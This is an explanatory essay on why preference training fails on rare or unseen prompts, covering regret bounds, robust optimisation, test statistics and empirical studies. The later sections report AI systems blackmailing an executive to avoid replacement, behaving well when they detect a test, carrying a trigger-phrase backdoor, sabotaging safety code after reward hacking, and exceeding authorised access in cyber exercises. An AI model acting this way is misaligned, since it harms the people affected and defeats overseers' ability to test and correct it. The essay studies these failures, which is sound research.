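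The oracle result does not follow from the paper's definition of feedback. In one world, annotators favour the better response with probability ½ + ε, and in the other with probability ½ − ε. Suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and A is better in the first world while B is better in the second. Annotators then favour A with probability ½ + ε in both worlds, so no number of labels can distinguish the worlds, even on marked prompts. The lower bound still holds, but it understates the worst-case regret, which is at least γ/2 however large n is.

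Both results also hold when the feedback is only noisy, so that labels favour the better response more often than not in both worlds. Reducing the regret to 1% of γ then takes about 43 labels on the marked prompts. Finding 43 such prompts takes about 43 million draws, but annotators need to judge only those 43 if the developer can recognise them.

Under the original definition, a developer needs correct labels for the affected prompts as well as a way to recognise them. Suppose annotators without medical training prefer reassuring replies to messages that describe the early signs of a stroke. A developer who knows that these labels are unreliable still needs someone, such as a doctor, whose labels favour the better reply.

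### Training for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation is a common response to prompt shift. The developer minimises the loss under the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded data, instead of the average loss on that data. Whether this protects against unseen prompts depends on how the method measures distance.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, in reward modelling, policy training and DPO. If a share s may move, the worst case within a batch of comparisons takes weight s from the comparisons with the lowest loss and adds it to the one with the highest. At s = 0.1, a single comparison about the emergency could make up more than 10% of its batch if it had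 the highest loss. But the algorithm only reweights comparisons in the dataset, so a request that isn't there has a weight of 0 at any s. High loss is also an unreliable sign of importance, because the comparison with the highest loss is often one where the annotator happened to pick the worse response.

Their theorem for reward modelling assumes that rewards are linear in known features. It guarantees that the algorithm comes close to the lowest possible worst-case training loss, which measures how well the reward model predicts labels. It does not bound regret on new prompts. For policy training, they also assume that every intermediate policy covers the best one on the sampled prompts, so the result still depends on coverage. In their experiments, robust training improved average accuracy on datasets not used for training, with a marked gain in reasoning.

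Averaging the loss over only the worst few per cent of prompts has the same limitation, as does considering every prompt distribution within a certain KL divergence of the original. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that both amount to reweighting the training prompts and leave the ideal policy for each prompt unchanged. Reweighting therefore matters only when a model is too limited to fit every prompt separately and has to sacrifice accuracy on some prompts to gain it on others.

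*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) deliberately protects only against errors in the labels. It treats the recorded prompts and responses as reliable, on the grounds that more data will reduce any uncertainty about them, while people will continue to disagree about which response is better. But collecting examples of a request with a probability of one in a million would take millions of comparisons, and more data from the same pool would never include a prompt that the pool cannot produce.

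*TPO* does allow new prompts. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability moves and how far it moves in the space of numerical embeddings that represent prompts. Moving a millionth of the probability by a distance of 1 adds only a millionth to the total, so even a small limit on the Wasserstein distance allows distributions with a rare prompt far from anything in the data.

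During training, however, the method can only imitate such prompts by shifting the embedding of each recorded prompt in the direction that increases the loss. It keeps the recorded responses and their label, which assumes that the preferred response remains better as the prompt changes. This is reasonable for a rewording, but an emergency request may have an embedding close to that of a student's question about first aid, for which annotators preferred a long explanation. Robust training would then strengthen the preference for a long explanation in the emergency. The method also allows for some labels to be wrong, which makes training more cautious about every preference but does not identify which ones should be reversed.

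*TPO*'s theorem assumes that the policy is log-linear in known features and that the feature differences, measured at the shifted prompts, cover every direction. In the ambulance example, no comparison varies the second feature, so the theorem does not apply. Where it does apply, the error in the weights shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons in the smallest group of users, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. These weights minimise the worst-case loss but may not give the best response to a particular prompt.

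## Why average guarantees say little about rare, costly errors

Even when a theorem's assumptions hold, a model with small average regret can fail completely on a small share of prompts. If one prompt in a million is an emergency request and each failure has a regret of 1, failing every emergency request adds only 0.000001 to the model's average regret. Over a billion prompts, that is about 1,000 failed emergency requests.

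Regret can even be negative while this happens. Suppose the comparator handles emergencies well but is worse than the trained model by 0.00001 on every other prompt. The trained model then has the higher average, because its small gains outweigh the failures. Training does improve results on some prompts while worsening them on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start.

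### Averages, tails and worst cases

A developer who worries about rare failures could score a policy by its worst case, meaning its largest loss on any prompt. A compromise is the tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk, which is the mean loss over the fraction of prompts the policy handles worst. The table compares these measures for three policies with losses between 0 and 1, then shows the first policy again with the loss for each failed emergency made a million times larger.

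| Policy | Average loss | Worst 1% | Worst millionth | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every emergency, perfect elsewhere | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Loses 0.01 on every prompt | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fails 1% of ordinary prompts, perfect elsewhere | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First policy, with the larger loss | 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If every failure counts as the same loss, the policy that fails every emergency looks best both on average and over the worst 1% of prompts. Averaging over only the worst cases reveals the problem only if those cases are about as small a share of prompts as emergencies are, and measuring the worst millionth takes millions of prompts. A bound on the average loss doesn't help much either. If the average loss is at most 0.01, the average over the worst millionth could still be as high as 10,000.

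Judging a policy by its loss on its worst prompt does expose the failure, but no learner can guarantee that this loss is small when a prompt is missing from the data, as the two-world argument showed. This measure can also hide differences between policies, because if one prompt is so garbled that every response to it fails, every policy gets the same score.

Averaging is not wrong in itself. Whitfill and Slocum adapt a classical result from decision theory, which applies to anyone whose preferences between models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Such a person ranks models by adding up some reward function over prompts and responses. A developer who thinks a failed emergency is a million times worse than a failed ordinary request can therefore build that factor into the reward and go on averaging, as in the last row. (Someone who would accept no risk of a death, however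 small, in return for better style would reject continuity.)

Regret bounds depend on the full range of rewards. Most assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the developer has to divide every reward by a million. A model that fails every prompt then has a regret of only 0.000002, so a guarantee that regret is at most 0.01 rules out no model. To ensure that the model fails at most 1% of emergencies, the developer needs a regret of at most 0.00000001. If regret shrinks as 1/√n, that takes a trillion times as many comparisons as a regret of 0.01. The true requirement may be far smaller, since about 11 million comparisons would contain enough emergency requests for the majority vote described earlier, but this doesn't follow from the general theorems.

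### What comparisons reveal about stakes

The developer also has to know that emergencies matter more, and preference labels are a poor way to learn this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate is already close to 100% once the reward difference is moderately large, so increasing the difference further hardly changes it.

| Difference in reward | Chance that the worse response wins | Expected upsets in 100,000 labels |
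|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 26,900 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 670 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.0002 |

If annotators labelled the same pair 100,000 times and never clicked the wrong button, the developer could probably tell a difference of 10 from one of 20, because the smaller difference would produce a handful of upsets and the larger almost certainly none. If annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time, the expected number of upsets is about 1,004 for a difference of 10 and 1,000 for a difference of 20, while chance alone moves the count by about 30 either way. Whitfill and Slocum also note that preference datasets typically contain only one label for each pair.

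The same flattening puts an exponential factor into the error bounds. At a reward difference of z, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is

1 / (2 + e^z + e^(−z)),

which is about 0.2 at z = 1 and 0.000045 at z = 10. In Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood, the number of comparisons is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest slope. Raising the largest difference from 1 to 10 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 19 million. Huang and colleagues call the similar factor in their bound for χPO intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

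The number of labels needed to estimate a large reward difference depends on which pairs annotators compare. Estimating a difference of 10 to within a standard error of 1 takes about 22,000 direct comparisons. If the developer has intermediate responses, each better than the last by 1, comparing neighbours gives the same precision with about 500 labels in total. For a difference of 20, direct comparison takes 485 million labels and comparing neighbours takes about 2,000.

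Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a related idea when collecting new labels during training. If the second response in each pair comes from a weak policy, the current policy's response nearly always wins, even when it is mediocre, so the label gives little information about how to improve it. Their algorithm works in intervals, draws the second response from the previous interval's policy, and favours exploring responses that might beat that policy's. The number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range, which no earlier online algorithm had achieved. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later algorithms that also use win probabilities to avoid exponential dependence on the reward range. But Chen and colleagues still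 bound average regret and draw prompts from ρ, so a request that is never drawn gets no labels.

### Rating severity directly

Whitfill and Slocum argue that a larger Bradley-Terry difference often doesn't mean higher stakes, though the analysis above assumes that it does. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. More labels would not help, because the win rate measures how consistently people choose, not how much harm the worse response does.

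Their impossibility theorem shows a similar problem with labels that record only which response is better. If one model does better on one prompt and a second model does better on another, two developers can agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which model is better overall, because they weigh the prompts differently. The developers' labels are identical, so any algorithm that uses only the labels picks the wrong model for one of the developers. The theorem matters when a model cannot do well on both prompts, since otherwise the developer has no trade-off to make.

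Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, each of which took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison, according to the annotators. They then changed the DPO loss so that the difference in implicit reward matches the stated amount. In a small test, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. The new method matched their preference in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO.

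When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset, the gains were modest.

| Measure on held-out comparisons | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The new method lost accuracy on style and gained it on comparisons that annotators valued more, as intended. Direct ratings also remove the exponential factor, because a difference of 20 is no harder to distinguish from 10 than 11 is from 1, provided the ratings are equally noisy.

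These ratings don't reach the stakes of an emergency, though. The amounts were hypothetical, and few were extreme. The paper gives 6.34 as an example of a high rating, for replacing an error message with a list of data structures, and 0.13 as an example of a low one. The paper's theorem that training on amounts finds the best model also requires enough data to cover every prompt and every pair of responses. Severity ratings can therefore correct how much weight training gives to an emergency that annotators see, but they don't help with the coverage problem.

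### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

A developer that can keep training after deployment may not need to cover every prompt in advance. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when continued training is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. Those periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. The condition also rules out AI systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

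More formally, let D be the most that any single decision can change expected utility, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. Let k be the delay, in decisions, before new data affect the model, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times

D × k × √T.

Cumulative regret is the total shortfall summed over individual decisions. If the training objective is right and the loss is convex, gradient descent keeps this total within a limit proportional to √T over T decisions, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision shrinks as 1/√T. The argument needs no coverage assumption, and the limit holds even when the inputs keep changing. For example, when a new kind of prompt causes some bad responses, the developer trains on them and the model adapts. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano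 offers a heuristic argument for them instead of a proof.

With D = 1, a delay of 1,000 decisions and a billion decisions in total, the limit is about 32 million, or 0.03 per decision. If one bad decision can lose a million, the limit rises to 32 trillion, while perfect responses to all the ordinary prompts would be worth only a billion. The formula still holds, but it permits unacceptable losses.

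The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the emergency request. Suppose the model initially responds wrongly and the developer needs 11 labels to correct it. If the developer collects one label each time the request arrives in deployment, the model fails about 11 people first. That would be acceptable if the failures were clumsy summaries, but here each one may lead to a death, and retraining comes too late for those 11 people. High-stakes alignment is the problem of avoiding such errors from the start, and Christiano writes that we don't know quite how to formulate it.

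Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage in that world if people could not understand the steps, because they would not know which decisions to correct.

### A safety case that depends on low stakes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's distinction to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. In the proposed scheme, two AI systems debate whether an answer or action is right, a model of human judgement picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out a research paper, and starts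 afresh.

The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to debate well.
2. Systems that debate well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

To support the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error could be as harmful as the agent's situation allows, and argue that serious sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate ε is 0.1%, so the agent makes 10 errors on average. If errors are independent, sabotage is extraordinarily unlikely when Z is 50 but almost certain when Z is 1.

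It matters whether errors are independent, and an average error rate doesn't show this. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and takes only bad actions in the thousandth has an average error rate of 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre after each run to prevent coordination between runs, but they acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. They also have a checker debate each finished paper several times, and they use the paper only if it passes every time. If each check independently missed 10% of false papers, six checks would let through one false paper in a million. But if all the checks shared a weakness, a false paper that exploited it would pass all six.

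In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause serious harm. The third also fails, because the developer can no longer wait for errors to occur and then train on them. The system might also behave well in training only to avoid correction, then act differently once deployed.

Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument by holding the debate over candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, and by generating many candidates to reduce the loss further. They think this might repair the third claim but would only partly repair the fourth. They also hope to reuse the evidence for the first two claims. For example, a method for finding contexts in which the model misbehaves could also produce training data that more closely resemble deployment. They think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes where mistakes are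 more severe, which would leave mostly harmless errors. They are "far from confident" in these techniques, and consider the whole argument too weak to rely on with current methods.

### What a clean test record proves

Developers can also test a model before release. If the chance of failure per prompt is p, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval after a clean record,

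p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for early medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event. For a language model, 100,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. At a rate of 3 in 100,000, a billion prompts would produce an expected 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about 3 million tests without a failure.

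Testing the emergency directly takes much less work, but the developer has to think of the emergency first. If the model passes 300 independently chosen versions of the request, its failure rate on such requests is probably below 1%.

The tests must also be independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. Running 10 prompts 100 times each gives 1,000 results but only 10 draws of a prompt, so even if no run fails, the model could still fail on up to 26% of prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined near-zero failure or success rates in developers' reports. One result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and another counted a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts worked, depending on the task. Neither count can be used directly in the formula, and a reported 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless the number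 of trials is also given.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent deployment, and success must carry over to cases beyond those in the test. The mix of inputs alone can change average accuracy a lot. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user with nine tasks like the first test for every one like the second would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%.

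A weaker form of the 3/n limit can hold under a known shift. If no prompt is more than w times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most w × 3/n. Here w is a limit on the density ratio again, and it is infinite if deployment includes prompts that testing could not produce. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) estimate the rate of failures that no test has shown, but their methods also need either test prompts that represent deployment or a known relation between test and deployment prompts.

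### When deployment makes rare prompts common

A type of prompt can become much more common in use than it was in the annotation pool. If a health service adds the model to its advice line, emergency requests might rise from one in a million prompts to one in a hundred. The average loss of a model that fails all of them would then rise from 0.000001 to 0.01, although the model has not changed. A heatwave or a widely shared recommendation could have a similar effect for a few days, which may be less time than the developer needs to retrain.

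Attackers look for failures on purpose. Suppose a developer has run 3 million clean tests and concluded that at most one prompt in a million produces a harmful response. If the rate is exactly that, an attacker who tries another 3 million prompts from the same pool has a 95% chance of finding one. A directed search can take far fewer tries. An attacker who finds a working prompt can reuse it as often as they like and share it, so its rarity gives little protection.

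An agent's actions also change the inputs it sees later. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of making a small mistake that leaves it in a state its training data do not cover, such as a half-deleted database. Over 100 steps, about 63% of runs would reach such a state. Testing single steps from recorded runs would miss these states, because the recorded runs came from policies that made different mistakes.

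A capable model might also fail strategically, behaving well whenever it detected a test and badly only when it detected a real opportunity to misbehave. Even millions of passed tests would then provide no evidence about its behaviour in those situations, because none of the tests would sample them.

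## How trained models have behaved outside their training data

A lower bound describes the hardest problem that fits its assumptions, and real prompts may be easier. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well preference training carries over from one prompt to another.

Failures on unfamiliar prompts are easier to observe than to explain, because missing data is only one possible cause. Annotators may have mislabelled similar prompts, the prompt may give the model conflicting objectives, or later reinforcement learning may have undone the effects of preference training. The best evidence that missing data caused a failure comes from experiments that add the missing data and change nothing else, but few studies have done this.

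### A game agent that learned the wrong goal

One of the clearest cases involves no preference data. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

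Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent, like a learner that cannot tell the A-world from the B-world, could not tell which goal was intended. Every reward was correct, so wrong labels can't explain the failure. Collecting fresh data during training didn't help, because the agent could explore only the levels it was given.

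Of the three gaps in coverage, only this one involves a test situation that the collection process could never have produced. The experiment also shows that the missing levels caused the failure, which became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels. That share gives a coverage coefficient of about 50 for the test levels, compared with a million for the emergency request.

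### Preference training on unfamiliar prompts

The CoinRun agents were trained from scratch, whereas a language model is trained on a large part of the web before preference training begins. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this helps by comparing reinforcement learning from human feedback with supervised fine-tuning on example responses.

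One study fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of such summaries, and then trained the model with reinforcement learning. It tested the model on news articles, which the Reddit data did not include. GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

The preference-trained model beat the fine-tuned one on both Reddit posts and news. Both models did worse on news than on Reddit posts, by similar amounts. The reward model agreed with the human choice almost as often on news (71.6% of comparisons) as on Reddit posts (75.8%), and annotators also agreed less with each other on news.

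Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model, a method called best-of-N selection. On news articles, this method's performance dropped about as much as that of the fine-tuned model alone. If the reward model had also become worse, the drop should have been bigger. Kirk and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the fine-tuned model, so a lack of comparisons on news articles was probably not the main cause. Part of the drop may not be a failure, because the human summaries used as the standard also changed.

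The second task was following general instructions. One test set came from a variety of public datasets, and a harder one contained prompts with several steps that build on each other. On the first, performance against the reference answers fell by about the same amount for all the methods, although the fine-tuned model's win rate in direct comparisons with the preference-trained model fell by about 3.5 percentage points. On the harder set, the preference-trained model held up much better. Preference training therefore had a clear advantage only on the most difficult of the three shifts.

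Preference training also made the summaries of any one post much less varied. That could make further rounds of labelling less useful, since rare good responses would appear even less often. A stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, although it might be expected to restore variety by keeping the model closer to the fine-tuned one.

In 2025, *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training the same model on the same maths problems with each method. Reinforcement learning brought only minor gains on maths but did less damage to performance elsewhere. This agrees in direction with the earlier result, but the rewards were based on checkable answers instead of human preferences, so the study doesn't show how training on human comparisons generalises.

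Preferences can also carry over between languages. OpenAI reported in 2022, as a qualitative observation, that InstructGPT followed instructions in languages that were rare in its training data. Li, Yong and Bach measured a similar effect in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). They used DPO with only English comparisons to make several models less toxic. For a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

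The training transferred better to languages whose sentences the model matched more accurately with their English translations. Feature coverage would lead us to expect this, because a comparison in English is informative about a Korean prompt only to the extent that the model represents the two similarly. The failure rate of 3.9% is far better than any bound based on density ratios could guarantee, but it is an average, and it would be unacceptable for emergency requests.

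### Adding labels from the new domain

In an experiment that was close to ideal, Wu and Choudhury (*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, 2025) trained reward models on labelled data from one domain and tested them on another. They then ran the same test on models trained on labels from the second domain. All the models started from Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters.

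They also tried a method called DIAL, which uses unlabelled text from the new domain. DIAL adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model and trains the critic to distinguish the two domains by their embeddings. At the same time, it adjusts the embeddings to make the domains harder to distinguish and trains the reward output on the labelled comparisons. If the method works, what the model learns about good responses applies to both domains.

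| Training domain and test domain | Labels from the first domain only | DIAL | Labels from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Clean text to noisy internet text | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten safety comparisons to the full dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The first three rows give the share of comparisons that the reward model gets right, averaged over languages or subsets of the data. The last row gives the correlation between the reward model's scores and human ratings.

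In the language test, labels in the new language raised accuracy by four points, so missing data caused some of the errors. DIAL achieved the same gain without any labels in that language, so the missing data was apparently text in the language rather than judgements about which answers were better. Even the models with labels from the test domain got a third of comparisons wrong, compared with half for random guessing, so most of the errors had some other cause.

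The safety comparisons involve no change of domain, since the ten labelled examples came from the same dataset as the test. Ten labels were enough for 84% accuracy only because the pretrained model already represents much of what separates safe answers from unsafe ones, which the worst-case theorems do not assume.

Missing labels had the largest effect on essays. Unlabelled essays helped only a little, while labelled ones raised the correlation from 0.52 to 0.86. Another possible explanation is that the short-argument labels taught the model a different standard. They are ratings of fragments, whereas the essay labels are ratings of whole texts, and a good essay needs more than a series of good arguments.

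Wu and Choudhury also bound the error in the new domain by the error in the old one plus a multiple of the distance between the two domains' prompts and responses. This bound can hold only if the same response is better on neighbouring prompts. Suppose a reward model scores response A 1 point higher than response B on each of two nearly identical prompts. If A is better on the first prompt and B on the second, the error as they measure it is 27% on the first and 73% on the second, although the distance is almost zero. DIAL would make things worse if it removed the distinction between an emergency and a student's question about first aid.

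Results on new prompts can improve without more data. Mandal and colleagues' robust training only reweights existing comparisons, yet it improved results on other datasets, which suggests that some of the loss in performance came from how standard training weighted its data.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one kind of prompt can also make responses to unrelated prompts worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning it. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as recommending harmful acts or saying that AI should rule over people, about 20% of the time. The original model never did.

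The open questions are again prompts that the collection process could not have produced, because the dataset consisted of coding tasks. But missing coverage alone does not explain the result. In a control experiment, the answers contained the same insecure code, but each request gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Neither dataset covered the open questions, so the difference must come from what the examples implied about the assistant's behaviour.

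The model learned from deliberately bad demonstrations rather than from comparisons. A preference dataset could have a similar effect if annotators rewarded a subtly harmful habit, but this experiment does not measure how often that happens. It does show that a developer cannot assume the model's behaviour on prompts the training data does not cover will stay as it was before training.

In another variant, the model gave insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers to the open questions mainly when they contained the phrase, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found little wrong.

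### Simulated high-stakes decisions

Unlike the studies above, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put models in situations where a single decision could do serious harm, using invented companies. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and access to a simulated email account. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair.

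Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The scenarios were designed to leave the model few other ways to reach its goal, so these rates are not estimates of how often models blackmail in ordinary use.

Scenarios like this are probably rare in preference data or missing from it, but outsiders cannot tell which because the developers have not published that data. The study therefore cannot show that missing coverage caused the behaviour. A conflict of objectives is a strong alternative explanation, since the prompt gave the model a goal and the harmful act served that goal or protected the model from replacement. When Lynch and colleagues removed both the conflict and the threat, the behaviour almost disappeared.

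Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. A model's statement about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether results from obvious tests predict behaviour in real emergencies.

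### Training that repairs only some contexts

Researchers who controlled the whole training process have produced more direct evidence on safety training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research.

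The researchers then applied preference training with ordinary chat-like prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. Safety training on a more varied set of prompts was an effective remedy. The misbehaviour therefore came from reinforcement learning, but it persisted on agentic tasks because the preference training lacked prompts of that kind.

Another remedy, which left coverage unchanged, was to say in the instructions during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. As with the computer security class, the effect of the same actions depended on the context the training data gave them.

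In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a failure of this kind to isolate the mechanism. They put a tag, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice science question, then trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,500 examples from two made-up characters. Alice answers questions with tag A and refuses those with tag B, while Bob does the opposite. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

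Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers on 480 questions, all with tag A. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with tag A and fell from 40% to zero with tag B. The questions were the same under both tags, so the model hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

A simplified model explains why. Let w be the probability that the model responds as Alice, and suppose that training can change only w. Under gradient ascent on the average reward, Barzdukas and colleagues' equations give

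rate of change of log[w / (1 − w)] = 2w(1 − w) × (Alice's average reward − Bob's average reward).

Both averages are over the training prompts. With tag A, Alice earns more than Bob, so w rises towards 1. Behaviour under tag B does not affect w, however bad it is.

Adding questions with tag B would not be enough in this simplified model. If each tag made up half of the training prompts, Alice and Bob would earn the same average reward, and w would not change. Better coverage helps only if training can also produce a third policy that answers under both tags. A real network can probably learn such a policy, but density ratios don't measure how easily.

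Barzdukas and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when they replaced the tags with two sets of questions. They planted the link between Alice and refusal themselves, so their result proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

In a further experiment, they replaced the tags with years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved performance on those tasks but left the model underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks marked 2026 fixed the underperformance on those tasks but not on tasks marked 2027. Retraining fixed each problem only after it had appeared, which is good enough under Christiano's low-stakes condition but not when stakes are high.

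### Tests of newer models and METR's review

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on and some of the usual safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the rate for this exercise was roughly 11% to 35%, though this is weak evidence about the rate on other tasks.

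Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. This false description, rather than missing training data, may explain the models' behaviour, because the same actions might have been acceptable in a simulation.

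The figures from that investigation also show how an average can hide a problem. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no case of similar severity beyond the four, a rate of one in 120 million. An earlier search had found three of the four in about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations where Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. That is one in 47,000, about 2,600 times the overall rate.

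Anthropic nevertheless rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's previous report rated this risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour broadly, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. It considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely, whereas for context-dependent misalignment it claims that the expected harm is low. It lists as limitations that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

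METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

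The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues did not test whether gaps in preference data cause misalignment, so their conclusion neither supports nor contradicts the coverage theorems. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, it could rise as they become more capable, even if their behaviour on unfamiliar prompts stays the same.

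## What can stand in for missing data

When no comparison covers the emergency request, a developer may still know of a response that is safe whatever the details, or someone may think of the request in advance and ask a doctor to label answers to it. Each remedy replaces the coverage assumption with a different one, which can also fail.

### A safe default

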